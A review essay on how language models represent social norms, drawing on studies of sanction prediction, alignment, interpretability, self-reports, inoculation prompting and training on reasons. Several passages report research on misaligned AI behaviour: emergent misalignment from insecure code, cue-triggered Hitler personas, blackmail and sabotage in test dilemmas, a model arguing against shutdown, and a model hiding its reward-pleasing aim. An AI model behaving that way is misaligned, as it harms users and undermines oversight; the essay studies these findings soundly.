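In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked about behaviour and obligation separately. Bicchieri, one of the researchers, bases her definition of a norm on the same distinction. The study's questions concern how people respond when someone breaks a norm, rather than the norm itself.

Rai and colleagues collected 450 scenarios of everyday misconduct, and 871 people judged how others *would* react and how they *should* react. The people reacting were family and close friends, weaker ties such as coworkers, or strangers. Possible reactions included doing nothing, gossip, confrontation, telling an authority and even praise. Six models answered the same questions, and the researchers classified each answer only by whether it involved a sanction.

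Each model's F1 score combines precision (the share of its predicted sanctions that people also expected or approved) with recall (the share of people's sanctions that it predicted).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model with either low precision or low recall scores badly. The six models averaged:

| Who reacts | What they would do | What they should do |
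|---|---|---|
| Family and close friends | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Coworkers, acquaintances and distant friends | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Another passage in the paper gives the two averages for what people would do as about 0.8 and 0.7, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Rai and colleagues conclude that language models are better at picking up regularities in behaviour than at representing the expectations behind them.

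Human disagreement could explain part of the gap. If people disagree more about what a coworker should do than about what a coworker would do, the majority's view will be harder for a model to predict. Rai and colleagues estimated how well a person could do by comparing each rater with the majority of the others, and found balanced precision and recall in every condition. But in the main text they describe agreement only as moderate overall and don't compare the two questions. Some scenarios may also have had only three raters, in which case each rater was compared with only two others.

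F1 also depends on how common sanctions are. A model that predicted a sanction every time would have an F1 of 0.75 if people named a sanction in 60% of cases, but only 0.57 if they named one in 40%. Gossip counted as a sanction, and people in this study thought it would happen but shouldn't, so sanctions may have been rarer among the "should" answers. That would lower a model's score on those answers even if the model were equally good at both questions.

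The models expected too much punishment, especially from people who barely knew the offender. In about 60% of their answers, people said that strangers would or should do nothing. Some of the smaller models overestimated gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by up to 66%. When the question changed from "would" to "should", the models tended to switch from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models thus treated the two questions differently, but often misjudged what people consider a proper response.

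### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) added a question about the model's own choice. The researchers gave six models cases in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, for example from a shove in a hallway to a beating that causes fractures, and the culprits from strangers to members of the witness's family. For each case, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether "you" report it.

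In more than 90% of cases on average, the models answered that it was right to report the culprit, but they predicted that people would do so in only about half. They predicted less reporting when the witness had a closer relationship with the culprit. In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend for burglary, but that people don't, partly out of loyalty. When asked what they would do themselves, the models again chose to report in more than 90% of cases.

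These models clearly give different answers about what is right and what is usual, and their answers about what they would do themselves match their answers about what is right. The study doesn't establish that their predictions of human behaviour are accurate. As a check, four people judged whether the crime *should* be reported in 80 of the cases, but their judgements aren't evidence of what witnesses do. What is right can also differ from what people demand. A family may demand that its members keep quiet about each other's crimes, even if an outsider thinks they should speak up.

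When a model answers yes both to whether reporting a crime is right and to "Do you report it?", the match does not show that a judgement about rightness guided the choice. A model trained to favour reporting crimes would answer yes to both. The answers differed in some versions of OLMo, an open model that the researchers tested in two sizes, each with two kinds of additional training. One version considered reporting right in 77% of cases, chose it for itself in 61%, and expected it of people in 13%. For another, the figures were 84%, 53% and 11%. In any case, the answer to "Do you report it?" is only a statement. To learn what a model would do, researchers would have to give it an opportunity to report someone.

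### Answers that drift towards the ideal

A model may distinguish the average from the ideal when asked about each, but mix them when asked for neither. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, argue that language models mix the two when choosing among many possible answers.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on an invented hobby called "glubbing", which was already reported in *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work. GPT-4 received the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45, and a grade for each number. In one condition glubbing was healthy and more hours earned a better grade, while in another fewer hours did. GPT-4 estimated the average correctly in both. But when the researchers asked for the first number that came to mind, its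 answers averaged 46.7 if more was better and 36.5 if less was better. When the grades were random, its answers did not shift significantly.

The evidence from real habits was much weaker in the 2024 version. GPT-4 gave an average, an ideal and a spontaneous number for 36 topics, such as hours of television per day. The researchers measured the drift by

(average − spontaneous number) / (average − ideal),

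which is 0 if the spontaneous number equals the average and 1 if it equals the ideal. For television, the three numbers were 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25, so the drift was 0.07. It was positive for 24 of the 36 topics.

However, GPT-4's spontaneous number was between 2 and 5 for most topics. For calories per day, it gave an average of 2,400, an ideal of 2,000 and a spontaneous answer of 3.7. The formula counts this as a drift of 6, or six times the distance from the average to the ideal, but 3.7 calories is not an idealised diet. GPT-4 also put the ideal at zero for about half the topics, including lies per week and parking tickets per year, so almost any small number could look like a drift towards the ideal. This problem doesn't affect the glubbing experiment, where the answers were of a sensible size and changed with the grades.

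The 2025 version extends the research to 500 concepts and 15 models. According to *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary of that version, the drift appears in all 15 models and grows with model size and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In one example, GPT-4 played a doctor and tended to recommend recovery times shorter than its own estimate of the average.

Instruction tuning may also distort spontaneous answers in another way. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it to this training. A model may give reasonable probabilities when asked how often each answer should occur, but its own answers don't occur in those proportions. This could make its answers unrepresentative even without a bias toward an ideal. It less easily explains why the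 glubbing numbers moved down when low numbers earned the better grades.

People mix the average with the ideal too. In an experiment by Adam Bear and colleagues, people estimated average television viewing at 3.38 hours a day and the ideal at 1.63, and their spontaneous answers averaged 2.87, between the two. These people could tell an average from an ideal. A similar drift in a model's answers therefore shows that some of its answers mix the two, but not that the model can't tell them apart. An ideal is also different from a norm, because someone who watches three hours of television a day usually doesn't owe it to anyone to watch less.

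### Training for approval and predicting behaviour

A "base" language model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it to be helpful, using people's judgements of its answers, and researchers call the result an aligned model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares how well 120 base models and their aligned versions predict 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, negotiation, persuasion and repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

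For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game, then read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject". The member of each pair whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions won the comparison. They left out pairs that predicted too poorly to compare, and ran further tests on other decisions:

| What the models predicted | Base model won | Aligned model won |
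|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Only the first round of the bargaining games | 32 | 61 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Aligned models thus predicted better when there was no history, and base models did better once people could respond to how the other player had treated them. Shapira and colleagues explain this by the kind of answer that earns approval in training. In theory, training for approval changes the probability of an answer x from π₀(x) to a value proportional to

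π₀(x) exp(r(x) / β),

where r(x) is the reward for the answer and β determines how closely the model has to stay to the base model. Suppose that, after a player has been cheated, a base model gives retaliation a probability of 40% and cooperation 60%. If cooperation earns 1 point more than retaliation and β is 0.5, its weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the probability of retaliation falls to 8%. A model like this would be pleasant to deal with, but it would often be surprised by people.

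Even when the prompt told the models to predict what a human would do, base models predicted better than aligned models in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. This suggests that mistaking the task for a request for advice doesn't fully explain why aligned models do worse. But each model had to answer with its next word, and a model that could reason first might better separate its prediction from its preference.

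"Normative" in the study's title covers both behaviour that people approve of, such as fairness, and the game-theoretic solution, and these can conflict. It covers the second because, in matrix games played once, aligned models' predictions were closer to a Nash equilibrium than base models' predictions were. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, which violates a norm of cooperation. The experiments show that alignment changes which human behaviour a model predicts well, but they don't test whether it can identify what players demand of each other.

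This may help explain how aligned models could predict appropriateness ratings so well. The ratings measure people's approval, which is also what the models' training rewards. A model could predict very well whether people approve of shouting on a bus but give a poor estimate of how many people do it.

### Components that respond to "good", "bad" and "morally"

Questionnaires don't reveal how a model reaches its answers. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked inside 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier research had found components that affect how a model completes a sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". Such a component might respond to moral content, to judgements of conduct in general, or to the word "morally".

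To separate these possibilities, they used 227 pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or so. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ by another standard, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip) or etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party). "Descriptive" pairs differ in how good a thing is, such as a harvest after steady rain or drought. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs.

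The researchers ran a model on the worse phrase of a pair, but replaced the output of one attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, with its output from the run on the better phrase. If the model's verdict improved, that head helped to produce the verdict. In each model, they tested ten heads they had already selected for their effect on moral sentences.

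These heads were not specifically moral. Their share of the total effect was about the same for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence (a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it). For descriptive pairs about things, the share was about a sixth smaller than for these other norms. But without the word "morally", it was just as large for phrases about luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, as for judgements of conduct. The heads seem to help the models judge things as good or bad, whether or not anyone has broken a norm.

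Cue words mattered more for another kind of component, the features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks down a model's internal state into many simpler patterns. Features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active for a descriptive phrase followed by "is morally" as for a moral one, and nearly inactive for moral phrases without the word. However, the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so they may have missed features that respond to moral content.

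The models nevertheless had information about which standard applied. When they completed a phrase with "is a matter of", the standard they gave the highest probability matched the annotators' choice in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. They could even distinguish driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which is mainly a moral matter, from leaving your own unfastened, which is mainly imprudent. In 23 such comparisons, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal states picked out the moral case 90% of the time. The example of the cricketers calls for this same distinction between what a person owes to others and what it would be foolish not to do.

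That information had little effect on the verdicts. In eight of the models, Liga and colleagues removed or exchanged the part of the internal state that pointed to moral words. In seven of the eight, this weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and other verdicts by less or not at all. By comparison, removing the ten heads reduced a model's preference for the better phrase by roughly a fifth to a quarter, for both moral and other norms.

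None of the pairs contrasts what is common with what is required. A descriptive pair compares a good harvest with a bad one. Researchers could use the same method to test the contrast between common and required behaviour, with phrases such as "what most people on this beach do" and "what people on this beach insist on". If the model's internal states differed between the two, researchers could remove the difference and check whether the model could still identify which behaviour it could safely skip.

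One experiment came a little closer to action by showing the models both phrases of a pair as options A and B and having them complete "I choose Option". They usually chose the better phrase. But removing the ten heads weakened this preference more than removing any of the random sets did in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in seven for the other norms. In the rest, the heads that help a model call mocking a child wrong may not be the ones that keep it from choosing to mock the child.

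## Whether a trained model can state what it has learned

Malle and colleagues argued in 2019 that an agent trained on behaviour cannot express what it has learned. Researchers can test this claim directly with language models. They fine-tune, or further train, a model on examples that show a behaviour without naming it. Then they ask the model to describe itself in a fresh conversation, where it cannot look back at its own choices.

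A model might report a tendency ("I choose the risky option"), a reason ("I care more about the size of a prize than about my chance of winning it") or a norm ("one ought to take risks"). Someone who always queues can know that they do without knowing whether they do it out of habit or duty. A correct report of a tendency therefore doesn't show that a model can also report its reasons or norms.

### Reporting a tendency

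Jan Betley and colleagues introduced this design in January 2025, in *Tell Me About Yourself*. In one task, their models learned to prefer risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. In another, they learned to write code with security holes. In a third, they learned to play Make Me Say, a game where a player tries to get someone to say a certain word without saying it first or revealing the aim. Afterwards the models could describe these behaviours. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that stated, "The code I write is insecure".

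Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three tasks with open-weight models:

| Task | One of the questions | Answers that matched the training |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | Whether the model prefers risk or safety | 100% |
| Insecure code | Whether it writes secure or insecure code | 82% |
| Make Me Say, with "ring" | Which of ten words it wants the user to say | 72% |
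| Make Me Say, with "spring" | The same | 68% |

Adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state produced matching answers about as often as fine-tuning did. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other produced matching answers only 10% to 22% of the time. So the models had apparently not acquired a general ability to observe themselves. A push towards risk may make a model both choose risky lotteries and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the answer depending on the choices.

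Such a report is still useful if it changes when the behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They first fine-tuned the models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original models scored close to 0.

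| Training so far | Harmfulness of the answers | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour, but after the second round of trivia they improved much more than the behaviour did. The harmfulness score counted only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, which makes the models look more harmful than they usually were. This scoring method cannot easily explain why the gap between self-ratings and behaviour was so much wider after the second round than after the first.

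Questions that offer a choice between "risk" and "safety" also make reporting easy. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked fine-tuned models more open questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Models from the Qwen3 family named the trained behaviour less than 10% of the time, whatever their size. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model, on many fine-tuned models with known behaviours. With the adapter, the smallest model named the behaviour 38% of the time and the largest 77%, although neither had been trained to report those behaviours.

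The fine-tuned models therefore contained information about their behaviour that ordinary questions rarely brought out. However, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter missed some behaviours entirely and reported others that didn't exist. Their own adapter detected all seven behaviours they tested and reported about half as many nonexistent ones as the other adapter did.

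Training can make a model's self-reports worse, as it did in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026). Agarwal trained a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitating recipes that lacked these ingredients, and another received a reward for leaving them out. Nobody told either version about the ban.

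| | Untrained | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it names as ones it avoids (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one banned ingredient when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The models followed a rule almost perfectly and could not state it, but this is weaker support for Malle and colleagues than it seems. To report that it avoids garlic, a model has to write "garlic", and the reward penalised the word in any context. The last row suggests that the models had learned to avoid the words themselves, even when describing what other cooks do. Someone who learned a kitchen's rule against garlic would still know that the restaurant next door uses it. Agarwal also tried rewarding a model for leaving the ingredients out of its own recipes and including them in a chef's, but that model included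 them nearly everywhere.

Reports of tendencies that nobody deliberately trained are weaker still. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as how often they would give up a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions hardly correlated with their behaviour (r = 0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but it was higher when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) and when the researchers substituted other models' predictions about *themselves* (0.35). The predictions seem to contain some information about how AI assistants behave and very little about how each model differs from other assistants. The models also described themselves as less harmful than a typical assistant.

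*Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar later found only narrow gains from such training, and the training also changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict. Their results don't refute the experiments on risk and insecure code. Those experiments trained models to behave unlike ordinary assistants, so a description of assistants in general would have been wrong.

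### Reporting a reason or a norm

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closest to testing whether models can report reasons. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data.

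The researchers then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and asked the models to state them. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and the original models' reports hardly correlated with them (0.10 and −0.01). Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations for other characters to 0.74 and 0.75. It also made the models better at reporting the weights they used in decisions that the researchers had not trained them to make.

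So a model can report, with moderate accuracy, what influenced a decision, which is a reason in a limited sense. The report can indicate that Macbeth's choice depended on ceiling height, but not whether he likes high ceilings or is buying for a tall relative.

A model can report many of its habits without reporting the aim behind them. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to a model that had learned 52 habits, all of which served to please the system that scored its answers. The model reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but it never mentioned that aim. Its earlier training had discouraged it from revealing the aim, so this result may not apply to ordinary models.

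None of these experiments shows that a model can report a norm it has learned from behaviour. Their questions are about what the model does, prefers or gives weight to. The training examples could hardly have taught it a norm, because Macbeth's choices would look the same whether he preferred high ceilings or the neighbours demanded that everyone buy a flat with them. If a model answered that one ought to buy such a flat, it would be guessing or drawing on something it had read before.

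The models in Vaugrante and colleagues' study produced harmful answers and also rated themselves as harmful. This suggests that they still judged their new behaviour by an ordinary standard. They had learned a tendency without concluding that everyone ought to share it, although the questions gave them little opportunity to state such a conclusion.

### The same outputs with a different explanation

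When examples of behaviour do not show the reason for it, accompanying text might. An early sign of this came from Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on insecure code became broadly harmful, which they called emergent misalignment. On the standard tests, this did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for the same code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. They suggested that the request gave the assistant a reason to write the code that involved no ill intent.

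Two studies in October 2025 turned this into a method called inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the behaviour they *don't* want the model to learn. They leave the outputs unchanged, and remove the instruction when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers to maths problems, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half during training, the model afterwards answered in French. In another experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. With the same instruction, the model learned to write in capitals, but in English.

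The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training examples, including the insecure code. Broad misalignment almost disappeared, though the models still wrote insecure code. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that only mentioned writing code for users did not. The improvement therefore depended on what the instruction meant.

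Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the output less surprising. Training adjusts a model to reduce −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the output in the example. In a simplified choice between Spanish and English, the pressure to change is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it (these numbers are invented). The instruction then reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05, and the pressure to learn to answer in Spanish falls in proportion. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

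Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found support for this explanation. The more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the instructions had no effect before training on a model that had not learned to follow instructions, but they still made it less likely to write code that only passed the visible test. Perhaps it learned to follow them during training. The wording also mattered in ways that are hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less inclined to agree with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

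These experiments show that the same outputs can teach a model different things depending on the text around them. This partly answers the problem of inferring norms from behaviour, because a written explanation can distinguish cases that look identical to an observer. It is not yet clear whether the model learns the explanation or just a cue for the behaviour.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found evidence that a trained model learns a cue. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with ordinary examples. When a question used the same unusual format as those answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten called themselves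 Hitler in at most 1% of their answers. With it, the nine models for which this inoculation succeeded named Hitler in nearly all their answers. They still named Hitler in a substantial number of answers when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

A person who has learned that they may jump a queue when a steward waves them through will not jump it when the steward tells them to wait. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker for situations in which misbehaviour was expected, and reports that an instruction containing the marker often brought the misbehaviour back even when the instruction was negated. Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4.1 models that had trained on insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose. The models looked safe in ordinary tests, but gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time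 when a question resembled the requests in their training examples.

According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts revive the behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the original instruction produced. This similarity predicted the prompts' effect better than similarity of wording did. Training a model on its own outputs can also narrow the range of prompts that revive the behaviour. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 trained this way misbehaved only after the exact instruction from training, in 12% of its answers, compared with 22% after training on another model's outputs.

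### Adding reasons to the training examples

As well as using inoculation to give a model an excuse for unwanted behaviour, developers can give it reasons for the behaviour they want. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes how Claude should behave and explains why.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training on good behaviour with training that also includes reasons. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma in which it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these in 22% of cases. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with added instructions, such as to be honest and think carefully about the role of AI, and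 removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaved just as well in these examples but more often explained its ethical reasoning. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

The instructions may also have improved the responses in other ways, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons. Another result makes it more likely that the reasons matter. A different set of examples, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, worked about as well with roughly a twenty-eighth of the text. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

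Kutasov and colleagues report that training was more effective when an instruction to be ruthless came before well-behaved responses, which mirrors inoculation. This fits the idea that models learn more from outputs that are surprising given the preceding text.

Training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one test. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently describe the values its developer wants Claude to have without fully presenting them as its own. This is the distinction between knowing a norm and accepting it, which Olson deliberately keeps in the theory.

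A smaller experiment separates the ingredients more cleanly. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model on maths answers in a box and then asked it questions on other subjects. They varied the sentence that came before each answer in training:

| Sentence before the answer | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
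| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| A neutral remark that the question is one of a larger set | 62.5% |

The sentence about the box resolves an ambiguity in the examples, which fit both "box maths answers" and "box every answer". But it states a tendency without giving a reason. The neutral remark doesn't mention boxes, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why it helped so much. Other filler sentences produced rates between 21.5% and 62.5%. Some of the benefit of adding an explanation may therefore be unrelated to its content.

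Training on reasons can also spread bad behaviour. In another experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy, a model argued most strongly against shutdown when it had been trained on responses that explained why its continued operation mattered. They also found that later training on harmless, unrelated examples could erase a behaviour learned in alignment training.

Rewarding good behaviour can also make it carry over to new situations, without written reasons. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewarded beneficial behaviour in 5% of a model's training data and improved the model's results on 7 of 10 alignment evaluations. Training for general helpfulness on the same conversations did not have this effect.

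### Whether the stated rule drives the behaviour

A model trained on reasons will often give reasons for its behaviour, but they may not be what determines it. People have the same problem when they judge first and justify the judgement afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, because the model produces them the same way it produces any other text and has no separate information about how it reached its answer.

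Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what influenced the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) measures this by inserting something into a prompt and recording whether the insertion changes the model's decision (I = 1 if it does, 0 if not) and whether the explanation mentions the insertion (M = 1 if it does, 0 if not). Faithfulness is the correlation between I and M over many prompts.

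Suppose an insertion changes the decision in 40 of 100 cases. The model mentions it in 30 of those 40, and also in 10 of the 60 cases where it made no difference. The correlation is then

(30 × 50 − 10 × 10) / √(40 × 60 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.58.

A model that mentioned the insertion in half the cases, regardless of its influence, would score about 0, however sensible its explanations sounded.

Current models' explanations of their decisions contain some information about their behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's decisions with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Those of the best models corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions, so the explanations still leave out a great deal. These results are compatible with the poor self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar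 found, because an explanation of one decision can help predict similar decisions even if the model cannot estimate how often it misbehaves across many situations.

Training can tie a model's explanations more closely to its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether their answer would change without a certain cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question. The correct explanations in the training data described an earlier version of the model, and the model's behaviour shifted slightly during training, although the researchers trained it to stay close to the original. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints and 63% of the time for refusals of users' requests. It could not have done this by repeating the explanations in its training data.

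Guo and colleagues also altered the model's internal state at many points while it processed a question. Alterations that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction (r = 0.89). The correlation was only 0.53 in a model that had learned the explanations without also being trained to keep its behaviour stable, and that model described its earlier version more accurately than its current one.

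A developer can also train a model to do what it says. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model's behaviour and stated rules to agree, but suggests that the model may follow its rules on the training prompts and depart from them on new ones. Such a model would be like someone who states a norm of queueing but queues only at the stand where they learned it.

Guo and colleagues' experiments used hints, the framing of a story and the user's role as cues, but the same method could test a norm that a model reports. If a model explains that it would join the end of a line on a beach because people there demand it, researchers could remove the demand from the description and keep the line. A faithful explanation would let them predict whether the model still queues.

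## Testing whole groups for norms, conventions and shared circumstances

A norm belongs to a community, so studying one child or one language model at a time can reveal only part of it. Some philosophers and biologists therefore look for norms in the behaviour of whole groups before asking what goes on in the members' minds.

Psychologists usually work in the opposite direction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, mental mechanisms lead people to adopt and enforce norms, which keeps the norms in place. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, object that researchers disagree about what these mechanisms are. Some think a norm requires a mental representation of a rule, while others think it requires a motive to punish, a certain feeling or a sense of acting together as "we". Someone who thinks norms depend on feelings would not be convinced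 that chimpanzees have norms by evidence that they represent rules.

Westra and Andrews start instead from the idea of a normative regularity, "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained when community members' reactions to those who follow or break it give others a reason to follow it. These reactions can be punishments, such as scolding or gossip, or rewards, such as praise.

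Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *In search of animal normativity*, illustrate the difference with animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the only water source. Their behaviour is uniform, but an animal that had never met another would drink there too.

Researchers can test whether animals maintain a pattern socially by watching how bystanders react when one of them breaks it, or by checking whether animals conform more when others can see them. In one experiment, chimpanzees copied their group's highest-ranking female, who exchanged a certain token for a piece of carrot. Most discovered that another token would get them a grape, which they preferred, but they kept choosing carrots. Westra and colleagues suggest offering them the same choice in private. If they then took the grape, the presence of others would explain why they had kept choosing carrots.

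### Three tests for any group of agents

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) extends this approach to AI. It argues that language models might sustain norms by means quite unlike human psychology, and that a search for human capacities would miss such norms. Its definition requires a regularity, social maintenance and multiple equilibria (similar communities can settle on different regularities).

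For social maintenance, the agents must be able to affect each other, have something at stake, and be able to reward or punish each other through that stake. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened, whether or not it has feelings about it.

| Test | What researchers do | What the pattern is if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Check whether the members' behaviour becomes more alike | There is no pattern to explain |
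| Removal | Take away the members' means of rewarding and punishing each other, and see whether the pattern disappears | A product of the environment, or something the members brought with them |
| Rerun | Start the group many times under similar conditions, and see whether it settles on different patterns | A product of how the members interact, which leaves only one possible outcome |

A behaviour that persists when an agent is alone can still be a norm if the agent's community maintained it earlier. Köster and colleagues' agents avoided the harmless green berry even when alone, but during training other agents had punished them for eating it.

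This exception makes the removal test harder to interpret. Suppose cricketers stopped reproaching teammates who fail to move in for a slow bowler. The fielders would still move in, because it is good tactics, but an observer might think they had internalised a norm from earlier reproaches. A better test would use a new team in which nobody ever reproaches anyone. If its fielders also learned to move in, we would not need reproaches to explain the behaviour.

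### A race for speed and a price war

On this definition, a behaviour can be socially maintained without being a norm. Anagnou and Salge give the example of high-frequency trading, where firms compete to react to price changes milliseconds before their rivals. Between Chicago and New York, a new fibre-optic cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. No firm would pay for these links without competitors, and a slow firm loses money to faster ones, so the firms' behaviour towards each other maintains the race for speed.

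But every market with this design ends in the same race towards the physical limit. If all the firms agreed to be slow, the first to invest in speed would ruin the arrangement, and the others could not punish it. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding, in contrast to the environmental scaffolding of the water source.

Pricing algorithms can behave differently. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let algorithms set prices in a simulated market, usually with two firms, and ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The algorithms used Q-learning, which stores an estimated value Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. Here the situation consists of recent prices and the action is the next price. After each round, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

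new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation),

where α is the speed of learning and δ is the discount factor. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. Even so, they typically arrived at prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one cut its price, the other responded with a temporary price war, after which both gradually returned to the old level.

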